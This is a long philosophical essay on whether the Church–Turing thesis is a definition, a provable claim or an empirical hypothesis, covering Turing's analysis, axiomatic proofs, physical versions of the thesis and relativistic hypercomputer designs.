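An explication, in the sense the philosopher Rudolf Carnap introduced, replaces a vague notion with an exact one for some purpose, and we judge it by how useful the replacement is. For example, temperature in degrees replaces "hot" and "cold". Murawski, who calls explication the standard approach to the thesis, says that the new notion must agree with the old one wherever the old one clearly applies or clearly fails to apply, but that we may settle doubtful cases arbitrarily.

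The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method. *Explication Defended* quotes Carnap's reply, in which he compares natural language to a pocketknife. A pocketknife is useful for many jobs, but some call for a chisel or a microtome, which cuts very thin slices. As Carnap saw it, Strawson was complaining that anyone who uses the special tool evades the question of how to use the cruder one correctly.

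Church's own wording fits explication best. He says his definition is "thought to correspond satisfactorily" to a somewhat vague intuitive notion, and he spends several pages defending it, which would be pointless for a stipulation. His defence is that two natural attempts at a wider definition lead back to the same functions. Under the first, a function is calculable if it has an algorithm, meaning a method that produces a series of expressions, each effectively calculable from those before it, until the answer appears. If "effectively calculable" means "recursive" for each step, the whole function is recursive too. Under the second, a function is calculable if one can prove its values in a system of logic. This leads to the same functions provided that the system's rules are recursive.

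Both arguments are meant to show that every effective calculation is recursive, but they assume that each single step is. Church knew this, and replied in a footnote that without some such assumption it was hard to see how "algorithm" could have an exact meaning. That is a fair reason to adopt the definition, but it would not persuade anyone who suspected that a single step could be effective without being recursive.

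### Gödel's change of mind

Gödel at first thought Church's proposal to define effective calculability as λ-definability was "thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Church told Kleene in a letter of November 1935. According to the same correspondence, which Boker and Dershowitz cite, Gödel thought it might be possible to start from axioms stating the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and see what followed. Church's other definition did not convince him either, although it was closely based on one Gödel had given in lectures in 1934. Gödel later said that at the time he was not at all sure his notion of recursion covered every possible recursion.

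Turing's paper seems to have changed Gödel's mind. Turing had asked what a person does when calculating, and had argued that a machine could take over every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kleene's impression that Gödel accepted Church's thesis only after this analysis appeared. Gödel later called Turing's definition "both correct and unique". Church wrote in a 1937 review that Turing's version had the advantage of making the match with the ordinary notion of effectiveness immediately evident.

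But Turing machines compute exactly the functions that Church's definitions already covered. Gödel changed his mind because he had found a better reason to believe that this class of functions was the right one. That would make no sense if the thesis were a stipulation, because a stipulation doesn't need a reason of that kind.

In 1946 Gödel gave another reason to be satisfied with the definition, which was that it did not depend on the choice of a formal system. Provability does, since a statement that one system cannot prove may be provable in a stronger one. But any function that one can calculate in a stronger system of the usual kind can also be calculated in the weaker one. This makes it much more useful to know that a function is not computable than that a statement is not provable, because a statement is only ever unprovable in a particular system.

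Gödel's view also differs from Carnap's. An explication replaces a vague notion, and in principle two different replacements might both be good. Gödel believed that the sharp concept already existed and that Turing had made it clear, so nobody who understood the question could choose another. De Benedetto (2021), in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, gives some reason to doubt this. He traces two different notions, which he calls computorability and algorithmability, to informal analyses of calculability by Turing and by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. He argues that the usual two-step account of explication can't adequately capture the difference between them, and proposes a three-step one. If careful analysis of one vague idea can produce two distinct notions, Turing's may not be the only possible one, even if both cover the same functions.

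### Who holds the view today

Textbooks often define "computable" in terms of effective methods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Alfonseca and colleagues instead define it in terms of Turing machines. Under the textbook definition, the thesis is still a substantive claim.

The logician Robert Soare has argued for treating the thesis as a definition. He compares it to the modern definition of continuity, which says that a function is continuous at a point if its output stays as close as we like to its value there whenever the input is close enough to that point. This definition replaced a looser idea of a curve without breaks, and hardly anyone now speaks of a "continuity thesis" that might turn out to be false. The logician Elliott Mendelson collected similar cases, such as the definition of a function as a set of ordered pairs, but he used them to argue that the Church–Turing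 thesis may be provable.

The comparison with continuity is probably the best argument for the definitional view. It explains why mathematicians can use the thesis every day without worrying about its status. Murawski sets out another argument, based on vagueness. If "effectively calculable" has borderline cases and "recursive" has none, the two cannot match exactly, so the thesis taken literally is either false or neither true nor false. It makes better sense as a proposal to replace the vague notion with the exact one for certain purposes.

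Turing took a position close to this in 1954, when he described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition" and recommended propaganda for it over proof. But Salmon (2023), in *Effective Procedures*, maintains that the ordinary notion of an effective procedure can be defined fairly precisely, even if not in purely mathematical terms. A more precise ordinary notion leaves less freedom in choosing a replacement for it.

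### Can a definition show that something is impossible?

A freely chosen definition of "effective method" cannot show that there is anything people are unable to do, just as defining "cross" as "cross on foot" cannot prove that a river is uncrossable. The logician Emil Post objected in 1936 that calling the thesis a definition hid the need to keep checking it.

The same problem arises with machines. One well-known textbook calls certain functions uncomputable by any "past, present, or future real machine". If "computable" means computable by an effective method, this follows from the thesis and Turing's theorem. But suppose some real machine produced the values of such a function by other means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the definition would only prevent us from saying that the machine *computes* them. Someone who wants to know whether a reactor's control program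 is safe could still use a machine that gives the right answer, whether or not we call its process computation.

This is a decisive objection to the thesis as a stipulation, but an explication can be judged against the notion it replaces. A thermometer scale on which ice came out hotter than boiling water would be a bad replacement for "hot", however exact it was. Likewise, Church's definition would be a bad one if someone found a method that plainly required only rote work and computed a function that no Turing machine can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes analysis of a word's existing meanings as part of the full procedure of explication, so the replacement can't be chosen freely. Miranda Vilchis (2019), in *Carnapian Explication and the Canberra Plan's Conceptual Analysis*, attributes the revival of Carnap's method to its revisionary aim, but if the revision goes too far,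 a proof of impossibility has little bearing on the original question.

The borderline cases matter less than one might expect, at least for negative results. Church anticipated that a reader might deny that searching through equations is an effective calculation unless there is a constructive proof that the search will end, one that does more than derive a contradiction from the opposite assumption. He answered that such a reader could take his definition in a constructive sense, and he left the exact criterion open. The ordinary reading admits every function that the strict reader would accept, and possibly more, so if nothing in the larger class solves a problem, nothing in the smaller class does either. Church's definition also includes methods that would take longer than the age of the universe, which only makes an impossibility result stronger.

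The remaining danger is an effective method that lies outside the class. The logician László Kalmár thought that no exact definition should fix the notion of effective calculability, because what falls under it keeps changing as mathematics develops. Calling the thesis a definition doesn't answer him, since he objects to having one. He needs a reason to think that future methods will also fall inside the class, and no definition can supply that. Kleene acknowledged this in 1943, when he wrote that even if we take the thesis as a definition, whether the theory built on it applies is still a hypothesis. An argument that no auditor's manual could fully verify AI systems is one application of that theory.

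## The view that the thesis can be proved

A proof of the Church–Turing thesis, unlike a definition, would give a reason to expect that no method invented in the future will compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Most of the dispute is about the premises of such a proof, and the natural place to look for them is the analysis in Turing's 1936 paper, which convinced Gödel. Turing did not call this analysis a proof. He thought that every argument for his claim had to rest ultimately on intuition and was "for this reason rather unsatisfactory mathematically". Boker and Dershowitz report that Gandy and Mendelson later held that he had proved the thesis.

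### Turing's analysis of calculation by hand

Turing used "computer" to mean a person who calculates. He asked what such a person can do, and Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint his answer in *Turing and Post on Computability*. For example, a person adding two long numbers in columns looks at two digits, remembers whether she is carrying a one, writes a digit and moves one column to the left, then does the same again.

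Turing first replaces the page with a strip of squares. People use both dimensions of a page, but they don't have to. In the addition, she could write the two digits of each column side by side.

He then assumes that she uses only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look so alike that she could not tell them apart. This restricts her little, since she can use a row of symbols in place of a new one, as we do when we write 17 with two digits. He also allows only finitely many states of mind, for similar reasons. With infinitely many, some would be so close that she would confuse them, and she can always avoid a complicated state of mind by writing more down. The addition needs two states, carrying and not carrying.

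There is also a limit, B, on the number of squares she can take in at one moment. Turing points out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. To find out, you have to compare them a few digits at a time.

Finally, he breaks the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each operation she changes at most one symbol, on a square she is looking at, and may move her attention to squares within some fixed distance. Turing says the argument still holds if she can also jump straight to distant squares marked with a special symbol, since there can be only finitely many such squares. If the mark is long, like the number in "Theorem 157767733443477", she has to check it figure by figure, which is a series of simple operations.

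Her state of mind and the symbols in view determine what she does next. With n states of mind, k symbols (counting the blank) and B squares in view, there are at most n × kᴮ combinations of the two. The addition has 2 × 10² = 200, plus a few for starting and stopping. A finite table can therefore list what she does in every situation, and such a table defines a Turing machine. The standard machine scans only one square at a time, but it can mark the B squares, visit them in turn and record their contents in its internal state.

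Gödel attacked the premise that the number of states of mind is finite, and Dershowitz and Gurevich also call it debatable in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis* (2008). Turing had offered a version of the argument that avoids this premise. In it, the person calculating stops after every step, forgets everything and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note replaces her state of mind, and together with the symbols on the tape it determines the next step and the next note. Turing then assumes that a formula of logic can express how each stage leads to the next. If so, a machine can write out the stages in order. This answers Gödel only if a note can hold everything that matters about her state of mind. That seems right for a calculation by rote, since a method that depended on something she could not write down would not consist of exact instructions.

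Another doubt, raised by Dershowitz and Gurevich, is whether a string of symbols on a tape can represent every complex data structure that a calculation might use. Smith similarly points out that people throw away scratch work and rearrange their pages, while a Turing machine's tape keeps the same shape, so it takes a theorem, not just reflection on what "calculate" means, to show that the machine can carry out the same calculations.

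### Gandy's principles and Sieg's conditions

In 1980 Gandy, a former student of Turing's, extended the analysis to machines. A person changes one symbol at a time, but a machine may change many parts at once. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, for example, every cell of a grid becomes live or dead at the same moment, depending on its own condition and that of its eight neighbours. Gandy proposed four principles:

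- The machine passes through separate states, each of which fixes the next. One can describe every state as a finite set whose members are themselves finite sets, and so on down to basic parts.
- These sets nest only to a fixed depth.
- One can reassemble the whole state unambiguously from parts of limited size.
- What happens to a part depends only on its surroundings, which are also of limited size.

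He proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a device obeying all four principles can. The last principle is the most important because it limits the size of the surroundings that affect each part. Surroundings of limited size come in only finitely many kinds, so a Turing machine can go through the parts one by one and look up each change in a table. In the Game of Life, the table has 2⁹ = 512 entries, one for each pattern of a cell and its eight neighbours.

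Gandy's principles exclude machines that vary continuously and machines whose distant parts affect each other instantly. He defended the second exclusion by pointing out that signals take time to travel. His theorem therefore depends on physics in a way that Turing's argument does not, and whether a real device could violate the principles is a question for physicists.

In the 1990s, the philosopher and logician Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's remarks about human calculators into exact conditions. A person can recognise only a limited number of symbol patterns at a glance and be in only a limited number of internal states. She can change only what she is looking at, and can shift her attention only by a limited distance. Her state and the pattern in view determine the next step. These conditions exclude reading a whole page at once, changing something out of sight, and tossing a coin to decide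 what to do.

Dershowitz and Gurevich object that Gandy's and Sieg's axioms describe states only as nested finite sets. The theorems proved from these axioms apply to a method that works with other objects, such as arbitrary networks, only after someone translates those objects into such sets. One then needs a further argument that the translation neither adds nor removes computing power.

### Four postulates about algorithms

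To avoid the translation, Dershowitz and Gurevich let a state be any structure, meaning a collection of objects together with operations on them. They assume four things about an algorithm that calculates with numbers:

1. It passes through separate states, and each state fixes the next one, if there is a next one. This excludes continuous processes, random choices and calculations that carry on after infinitely many steps.
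2. All its states are structures with the same finite list of named operations, and it treats structures of the same form alike. This excludes methods that depend on irrelevant features of the representation, such as the thickness of the paper.
3. The values of a fixed, finite list of expressions settle what changes at each step. This excludes infinitely long programs and steps that inspect an unlimited amount of data.
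4. It starts with only its input and basic operations such as addition and multiplication. This excludes an oracle, an imagined component that answers an undecidable question correctly in one step.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, meets all four. As long as b is not zero, the method replaces a with b, and b with the remainder from dividing a by b. When b reaches zero, a is the answer. Starting from 18 and 12, this gives 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. However large the numbers are, each step depends only on the values of a, b, zero and the remainder. By contrast, the instruction "check all numbers to see whether any solves this equation" is not a legitimate single step, because it covers an unlimited number of cases.

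Gurevich had already proved the first part, which is that for any method that satisfies the first three postulates, a finite list of commands of the form "if this condition holds, make this change" can reproduce every step. The list of expressions in the third postulate is finite, so there are only finitely many patterns of equal and unequal values among them. By the second postulate, nothing else about the values can matter, so it is enough to have commands for each pattern. Under the fourth postulate, an ordinary program can carry out these commands, because it only has to do arithmetic and store finitely many values at a time. The function is therefore recursive, and a Turing machine can compute it.

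Dershowitz and Gurevich also prove a version for algorithms that start with richer objects, such as words or networks. Here they have to exclude numberings of programs that reveal which ones halt, since Rescorla's objection relies on one. They require an encoding that turns the starting operations into recursive ones and is itself recursive on whole numbers. This avoids the circularity Rescorla complained of, because "recursive" has an exact definition. But it also builds Turing computability into the premises, and a sceptic can fairly ask why every effective starting operation should be recursive. The version for plain arithmetic is more convincing because it starts with only zero, adding one and a test for equality, and nobody doubts that a Turing machine can compute those.

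The postulates describe an algorithm that runs from input to output without outside help, which does not fit an auditor who questions a system and chooses each question based on the last answer. Boker and Dershowitz describe one way to apply the thesis to such cases by treating each round as a separate calculation whose input includes the latest reply and a record of the current state.

### Kripke's route through logic

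Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, complained that logicians had overemphasized Turing's paper as the justification for the thesis. His own argument, which he developed further in 2013, treats a calculation as a special kind of deduction. The instructions and the input are the premises, and the output is a conclusion.

Suppose one can write the premises in first-order logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows from first-order premises has a formal proof from them. A Turing machine can check a formal proof, because this only involves comparing strings of symbols, and it can generate all possible proofs one after another. To double 2, for example, it would start from the two equations that define the doubling function d, along with some basic facts about addition, and go through the proofs until one ended in "d(2) = 4". This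 would be very slow, but the thesis doesn't limit how long a computation can take.

Church's similar argument about provable values had to assume that the rules of the logical system were recursive. The rules of first-order logic demonstrably are, so the remaining assumption is that every calculation can be stated in first-order terms. Dershowitz and Gurevich trace this assumption to "Hilbert's thesis", the claim that a first-order language can express any mathematical argument.

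The argument excludes instructions that fix an answer without giving any way to derive it. "Print 1 if this program runs forever and 0 if it stops" has a correct output for every program and can be written in first-order logic. But for some programs the correct output does not follow from the instruction and the basic facts of arithmetic, so this does not count as a calculation. This seems right, since the instruction gives no steps to follow.

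Hilbert's thesis also links an informal notion to a formal one, so Kripke has replaced one thesis with another. This may still be a good exchange, because mathematicians have long experience of putting arguments into first-order form, and most of those arguments have nothing to do with computability.

### Proofs about informal notions

Many logicians think that no such argument can be a proof, because "effective method" is not a mathematical term. Mendelson attacked this view in *Second Thoughts about Church's Thesis and Mathematical Proofs* (1990). Boker and Dershowitz quote him as saying that it is "completely unwarranted" to call the thesis unprovable just because it equates a vague notion with a precise one. In a later essay he questioned whether the two notions differ in precision. We understand the definition of a recursive function only if we already understand the words in it, and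 eventually we rely on undefined words.

Smith gives an example of a textbook theorem that involves the informal notion of effective calculability. The primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those one can program using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Each has a finite definition, so one can list the definitions of all those that take one number. Let fₙ be the function given by the nth definition, and let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can calculate g(n) by finding the nth definition, applying it to n and adding one. But g differs from every function on the list, since it differs from the nth one at n. So some effectively calculable function is not primitive recursive. Hardly anyone would deny that this is a proof.

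The example is also a reason for caution about claims to have captured every calculable function. Dershowitz and Gurevich quote the logician Henk Barendregt's account of how, for some time after 1923, people thought that the primitive recursive functions were all the calculable ones, until Wilhelm Ackermann found an exception in 1928. The construction of g doesn't work against Turing machines, because if the nth machine runs forever on input n, it has no output there for g to differ from. To make the construction work, one would first have to exclude every machine that runs forever on some input, and no Turing machine can do that.

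The philosopher Janet Folina accepts that there is convincing evidence for the thesis, but reserves the word "proof" for deductions within a well-defined system. Smith replies that the word matters little, and that the important question is whether there is an argument for the thesis as compelling as the one about g, or only the sort of evidence that supports Goldbach's conjecture. That conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have confirmed it for a huge number of cases without proving it.

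In his textbook on Gödel's theorems, Smith offers a "squeezing argument", a form of reasoning that the logician Georg Kreisel had used for logical validity. The idea is to trap an informal notion between two formal ones and then prove that the formal ones coincide. For calculation, it goes like this:

1. If a Turing machine can compute a function, so can an effective method.
2. If an effective method can compute it, so can a Kolmogorov–Uspensky machine.
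3. If a Kolmogorov–Uspensky machine can compute it, so can a Turing machine.

A Kolmogorov–Uspensky machine works on a network of cells instead of a tape. At each step it can add, remove or reconnect cells only within a small region of fixed size. The third claim is a theorem and the first is uncontroversial, so the argument depends on the second. The second claim is easier to accept than a direct claim about Turing machines, because the network can change shape, as the arrangement of a person's papers can.

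Dershowitz and Gurevich doubt that every algorithm fits the limits on these networks, in which each cell can have only a limited number of links. Smith thinks that anything more general than a Kolmogorov–Uspensky machine goes beyond the thesis, which concerns small steps that an agent of limited abilities can take. His argument seems stronger for human calculators, because a person faced with a cell that has a million links would have to follow them a few at a time.

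### Open texture and Kalmár's objection

The philosopher Stewart Shapiro objects that, before the 1930s, the notion of computability was not definite enough for anyone to prove a theorem about it. He says it had what Friedrich Waismann called "open texture", meaning that its established use left some possible cases undecided. For example, earlier usage did not settle whether a method counts as effective if it needs more paper than the universe could hold. On Shapiro's view, logicians partly decided such questions in the 1930s, so no proof can show that "computable" had meant "Turing-computable" all along.

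This may well be right about the history. But Smith's argument applies to the notion once people have specified that they mean a finite procedure made of small steps that require no insight. To block the proof, someone has to show that this sharper notion still has open texture. The notion would also have to be open to including more methods, since an impossibility result still holds if we only exclude methods that need too much paper.

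Kalmár's 1959 argument against the plausibility of the thesis does point in the right direction. Put in terms of programs, it is roughly that we can find out whether a program halts by running it while looking for a proof that it never will. The proof may use any correct reasoning, not only what some fixed formal system allows. If the program halts, the run will eventually show it, and if it doesn't, someone may find the proof. Kalmár regarded this as an effective procedure. If it is, and the thesis is true, it must fail for at least one program, which runs forever although no correct reasoning could show that it does. He found this hard to believe, but did not claim to have refuted the thesis.

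Kalmár's procedure includes an instruction to use any correct reasoning, which nobody can follow by rote. The procedure therefore fails Kleene's requirement that one be able to describe an algorithm completely before applying it. A search through the proofs of one fixed system would meet this requirement, but a Turing machine can carry out that search too, and the search will miss some of the programs that never halt. Kalmár's procedure therefore isn't a counterexample to the thesis. But his point about mathematicians still holds, because the thesis does not rule out that they could settle every case by inventing new kinds of proof as they go. A team that tests an AI system while looking for an original proof that it is safe works in much the same way.

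### Moving the thesis into the axioms

Boker and Dershowitz report a more general complaint, that any such proof only replaces the thesis with another thesis, that the axioms capture effective calculation. Defenders answer that every proof starts from assumptions. One can also ask whether the axioms of set theory fully capture what we mean by a set, but few people conclude that set theory proves nothing.

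This is a good answer, but a proof is useful only if its premises are easier to accept than its conclusion. Most of Turing's premises are easier to accept: someone who has never heard of an uncomputable function can still judge whether people can take in a whole page of digits at a glance. But the requirement that all starting operations be recursive would be obvious only to someone who already trusted something close to the thesis.

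Dershowitz and Gurevich do not claim to have ended the debate, but they say that anyone who believes in an effective method beyond Turing machines must now reject at least one of their postulates, and that the continual checking Post asked for can concentrate on these. Logicians can also keep looking for weaker premises. The doctoral dissertation *Reflections on Mechanism* finds unconvincing parts in all the classical arguments for the thesis, including Turing's, but argues that more general versions of Turing's analysis can avoid some of these. In *Remarks on Church's Thesis*, Friedman (2016) says that every formulation of the thesis he has seen amounts to a request for a striking theorem that derives computability from unexpectedly weak conditions. He thinks the real discussion begins when people propose and compare such proofs.

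A proof assistant, a program that checks every line of a formal proof, could confirm that the thesis follows from a given set of postulates, but finding out whether those postulates are true of people who calculate by rote requires looking at what people can do.

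## The view that the thesis is an empirical hypothesis

The logician Emil Post thought that the thesis records a discovery about what people can do. *Finite Combinatory Processes* (Post 1936) describes a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark an empty box, erase a mark, step left or right, and check whether the box he is in has a mark. A finite numbered list of directions specifies what he does and which direction he follows next. Post developed this independently of Turing, and it is almost a Turing machine with a person in place of the scanner.

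Post expected his worker to be able to calculate exactly the recursive functions. He planned to describe increasingly broad ways of working with symbols and to show that each one reduces to the worker's operations on boxes. Until someone showed this, he offered the claim that they all reduce in this way as a "working hypothesis", and he thought that Church's identification of effective calculability with recursiveness was one too. If the plan succeeded, the hypothesis would become a "natural law", which he distinguished from a definition or an axiom. He thought that Church's results would apply to all methods of solving a problem only if this happened.

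In a footnote, Post complained that treating the thesis as a definition hides the need for "continual verification". He described it as a discovery about the limits of the "mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens". He also wrote that existing work had already taken the thesis well beyond a working hypothesis, so he did not think it was shaky. The conservation of energy has a similar status, since physicists rely on it completely but learned it from experience and not from the meaning of "energy".

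One can accept Turing's analysis of calculation and still agree with Post that the thesis is an empirical hypothesis. Turing defended some of his premises by pointing out that human memory is limited. In *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* (2019), Copeland and Shagrir argue that such premises lie outside mathematics if their truth depends on contingent facts about people.

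### The inductive evidence

Copeland and Shagrir report that Kleene listed four kinds of argument for the thesis. Two are deductive: Turing's analysis, and the argument that a calculation is a deduction in first-order logic. The other two, which textbooks always give, are inductive. One is that attempts to refute the thesis have failed. The other is that very different definitions of computability pick out the same functions.

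By the end of 1936 there were four definitions of computability: Church's lambda calculus, the recursive functions, Turing's machines and Post's boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* says that logicians of the time were surprised that the definitions agreed, and took the agreement as evidence that they had found the right notion.

The definitions provably agree, but they could do so because they all leave out the same thing. People who count the fish in a lake using nets with the same mesh will get similar numbers and all miss the small fish. Church, Turing and Post were working on closely related problems in logic, and all wanted to capture what a person can do by rote. Their definitions are therefore less independent than measurements of the speed of light by different methods.

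Computer scientists have since studied many processes that work very differently from a clerk. Copeland and Shagrir mention parallel algorithms, quantum algorithms and algorithms based on slime moulds. A Turing machine can't extend a pseudopod as a slime mould does, so a thesis that covers such algorithms has to be about which outputs go with which inputs, rather than how the process works. Nobody has yet shown that a process of this kind can, in practice, match inputs to outputs in a way that no Turing machine can.

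The lack of a counterexample is stronger evidence for the thesis the harder people have looked for one. Kalmár tried to find one in the 1950s, and Copeland and Shagrir name Doukas Kapantais as a more recent critic. The thesis has also lasted for ninety years, whereas the idea that all calculable functions are primitive recursive lasted about five.

Copeland and Shagrir consider the arguments for the original thesis "more than sufficient to establish" it, though not a mathematical proof. This seems right for people who calculate by rote. Turing's analysis probably provides most of the support, because it explains why the definitions of computability agree. An agent with limited senses and memory has to work in small steps. The analysis gives much less reason to expect the same limit for a device that doesn't work this way.

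### From human calculators to physical devices

Some critics think the distinction between people and machines is an excuse. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, an older paper posted to a preprint server in 2025, argues that Copeland and others restrict the thesis to humans because they believe machines can do more and the thesis would be false if it covered them. But a reading can be correct whatever its supporters' motives, and several of Turing's premises, such as the limit on how many symbols one can take in at a glance, are plainly about a person. There is also some historical evidence against the human-only reading, since Church's 1937 review explained Turing's notion in terms of a computing machine of finite size with working parts of finite size.

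The agreement between four accounts of calculation by rote supports only the claim about people, not the one about physical systems. Dresner (2008) asks why, if the physical claim merely extends a limit on human calculators to physics, it is so hard to find counterexamples to it. Part of the answer may be that models taken from physics also agree with Turing machines. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) note that idealised billiard balls and quantum circuits compute exactly what Turing machines do. They add that each physical theory has its own version of the physical thesis, and some versions may be true while others are false.

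The physicist David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently stated similar versions in 1985. Copeland and Shagrir combine them into the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Deutsch noted that a Turing machine could not simulate every system *perfectly*. In classical physics, quantities such as position vary continuously, and most of their possible values are infinite decimals that no Turing machine can print. He therefore introduced a universal quantum computer, which he described as "capable of perfectly simulating every finite, realizable physical system".

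According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the Church–Turing thesis is a special case of Deutsch's principle, since computers are physical objects. This is nearly right, because a person with a pencil is a physical system too. But the thesis also assumes unlimited paper and time, which no finite system has.

### Modest, bold and super-bold versions

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguishes a modest physical thesis from a bold one, and Copeland and Shagrir add a "super-bold" version:

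- **Modest:** a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes.
- **Bold:** a Turing machine can simulate every physical process.
- **Super-bold:** a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of the behaviour of every physical system.

The super-bold version includes questions about a system's entire future, such as whether a computer will ever stop. A Turing machine can simulate a computer with unlimited memory step by step, as the bold version requires, but no Turing machine can determine for every program whether the computer will ever stop.

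A material has a "spectral gap" if there is a definite jump from its lowest energy level to the next. In 2015, Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a material has a spectral gap from a description of how the atoms in its lattice interact. They did this by encoding the halting problem in such descriptions. They admitted that their model was highly artificial. If real materials could behave like this, the super-bold version of the thesis would be false, but a Turing machine might still be able to simulate every process involved.

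A different challenge to the bold version comes from Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed in 1981 that a wave can start from computable conditions, obey the wave equation and still develop in a way that no Turing machine can calculate. It is an open question whether those starting conditions are physically possible. Even if they are, the result would not refute the modest version, because on any ordinary view a wave spreading through space is not computing anything.

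The modest version matters most for verification, because an uncomputable process is no help to an auditor who can't use it. Piccinini's account includes a "usability constraint", which requires that a finite observer be able to use the process to obtain the values they want. He argues that nobody has shown that the proposed counterexamples meet this constraint. In a blog post, *Deflating Hypercomputation*, he says that a usable scheme would be "really cool" but that he doesn't expect one soon.

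Schmitz (2023), in *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation*, objects that this reasoning is circular. A usable device must be one that people can build, but we can't know what people can build without already knowing which physical processes they can use to build it. Schmitz thinks that Piccinini assumes, without saying so, that builders can use only Turing-computable processes, and that this may make the modest thesis look more likely than it is. If he is right, a definition of usability cannot settle whether the modest thesis is true without further assumptions about physics.

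Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that even the super-bold version is false in the actual universe, but they think it is too early to assert that any of the three versions is true.

### A computer with an infinite past

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical device that computes something no Turing machine can. The best-known design relies on general relativity, in which two clocks can measure very different amounts of time between the same events. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) traces the idea to a seminar that István Németi gave in 1987. David Malament and Mark Hogarth then worked out what kind of spacetime the design needs.

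A Malament–Hogarth spacetime contains a path that takes forever to travel, as measured by a clock carried along it, but that lies entirely in the past of some event elsewhere. An observer can reach this event in a finite time by her own watch. By then she can have received a signal from any point on the endless path. To find out whether a program P halts on input x, she does the following:

1. She writes "never halts" on a slip of paper and gives P and x to an ordinary computer, which then travels along the endless path.
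2. The computer runs P on x. It sends her a signal if P stops, and otherwise sends nothing.
3. She travels to the event. If a signal arrives on the way, she changes the slip to "halts".
4. When she has reached the event, she reads the slip.

If P halts, it does so after finitely many steps, and the signal reaches her in time. If she receives no signal, P never halts, because the computer's whole endless run is already in her past.

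The same procedure works for any question about whether a search will ever find something. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) uses the example of whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. The computer goes through the possible proofs and sends a signal if it finds a contradiction.

Németi and his colleagues suggest using a rotating black hole. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in. She crosses the outer horizon, beyond which nothing can return to where it came from, and after a finite time by her watch she reaches a second, inner horizon. At that point the computer's infinite future lies in her past. Etesi and Németi explain in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* that a black hole that doesn't rotate wouldn't work, because its singularity would inevitably destroy her, and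 the answer might have to travel faster than light to reach her before then. Németi thinks she could survive in a rotating one and carry on using the result.

The usual definition of an effective procedure requires a finite number of steps. Copeland (2002) points out that one could instead require a finite amount of *time*. The two definitions differ for an imaginary machine that takes half a minute over its first step, a quarter of a minute over the second, and so on, and so completes infinitely many steps within a minute. Under the usual definition, this machine would not be following an effective procedure. It would refute the modest physical thesis but not the original one, since nobody can carry out infinitely many steps by hand.

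### What the machine needs from physics

According to Copeland and Shagrir, Németi's group maintains that its machine does not conflict with accepted scientific principles and that people might even build one some day. For the machine to work, the black hole would have to last forever, because the computer runs forever. The computer would need unlimited memory and could never break down. The signal would have to reach the observer in a form she can read, and she would have to survive long enough to read it.

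*The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) calls it debatable whether Malament–Hogarth spacetimes are physical, because they conflict with Roger Penrose's cosmic censorship hypothesis. In these spacetimes, complete information about the universe at one moment does not determine everything that happens later, and the hypothesis says, roughly, that this cannot happen in nature. The paper also mentions technical problems with sending the signal.

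Borsten and Kim add objections from quantum theory. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off radiation. Surrounding a black hole with radiation of the same temperature could sustain it forever, because it would gain as much energy as it loses. But the computer would be exposed to that radiation too. Particles energetic enough to destroy it would be extremely rare, but over an infinite time one would almost certainly arrive. If the computer can withstand energies up to E in radiation of temperature T, the logarithm of its expected lifetime is roughly E/T. A tough computer in cold radiation would therefore have an enormous but finite expected lifetime.

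Some black holes have a temperature of zero, so the computer need not face this danger. For these black holes, Borsten and Kim rely on a proposed principle of quantum gravity, which implies that an observer who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up. Other researchers have found by calculation and by proof that small disturbances make the geometry at the inner horizon break down.

A similar limit applies without black holes. An observer who keeps accelerating ages less than a computer that drifts freely between the same two meetings, so the computer gets extra time to work. But quantum theory predicts that acceleration makes empty space seem hot. Let τ be the time that passes for the observer, T the highest temperature she can withstand, and α the computer's time divided by hers. In units where the speed of light and the other relevant constants equal 1, Borsten and Kim derive

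ln α ≤ πTτ.

The computer's advantage can therefore grow exponentially with the length of her trip, but it is always finite. That would be very useful for ordinary calculations, but it doesn't solve the halting problem. If P is still running after a trillion years of computer time, she doesn't know whether it will ever stop.

Part of this case is conjectural because it uses unproved claims about which theories are compatible with quantum gravity. It also does not cover an observer who consists purely of information and could travel at the speed of light. But it does test the physical thesis against physics. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) instead states that nobody has shown any hypercomputer to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis". The original thesis does not apply to such machines, and the physical thesis cannot be used to rule them out because it is the claim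 they would test. The paper has a stronger argument when it points to the lack of empirical evidence for hypercomputation.

### Quantum computers and random numbers

Quantum computers do not solve the halting problem, because a Turing machine can simulate them. The state of n quantum bits corresponds to a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each operation is arithmetic on that list. A Turing machine can do this arithmetic to any required accuracy and work out the probability of each result. The simulation may be too slow to be practical, since 50 quantum bits require a list of about 10¹⁵ numbers. This matters for the extended Church–Turing thesis, which is about efficient simulation, but it does not change which problems are decidable.

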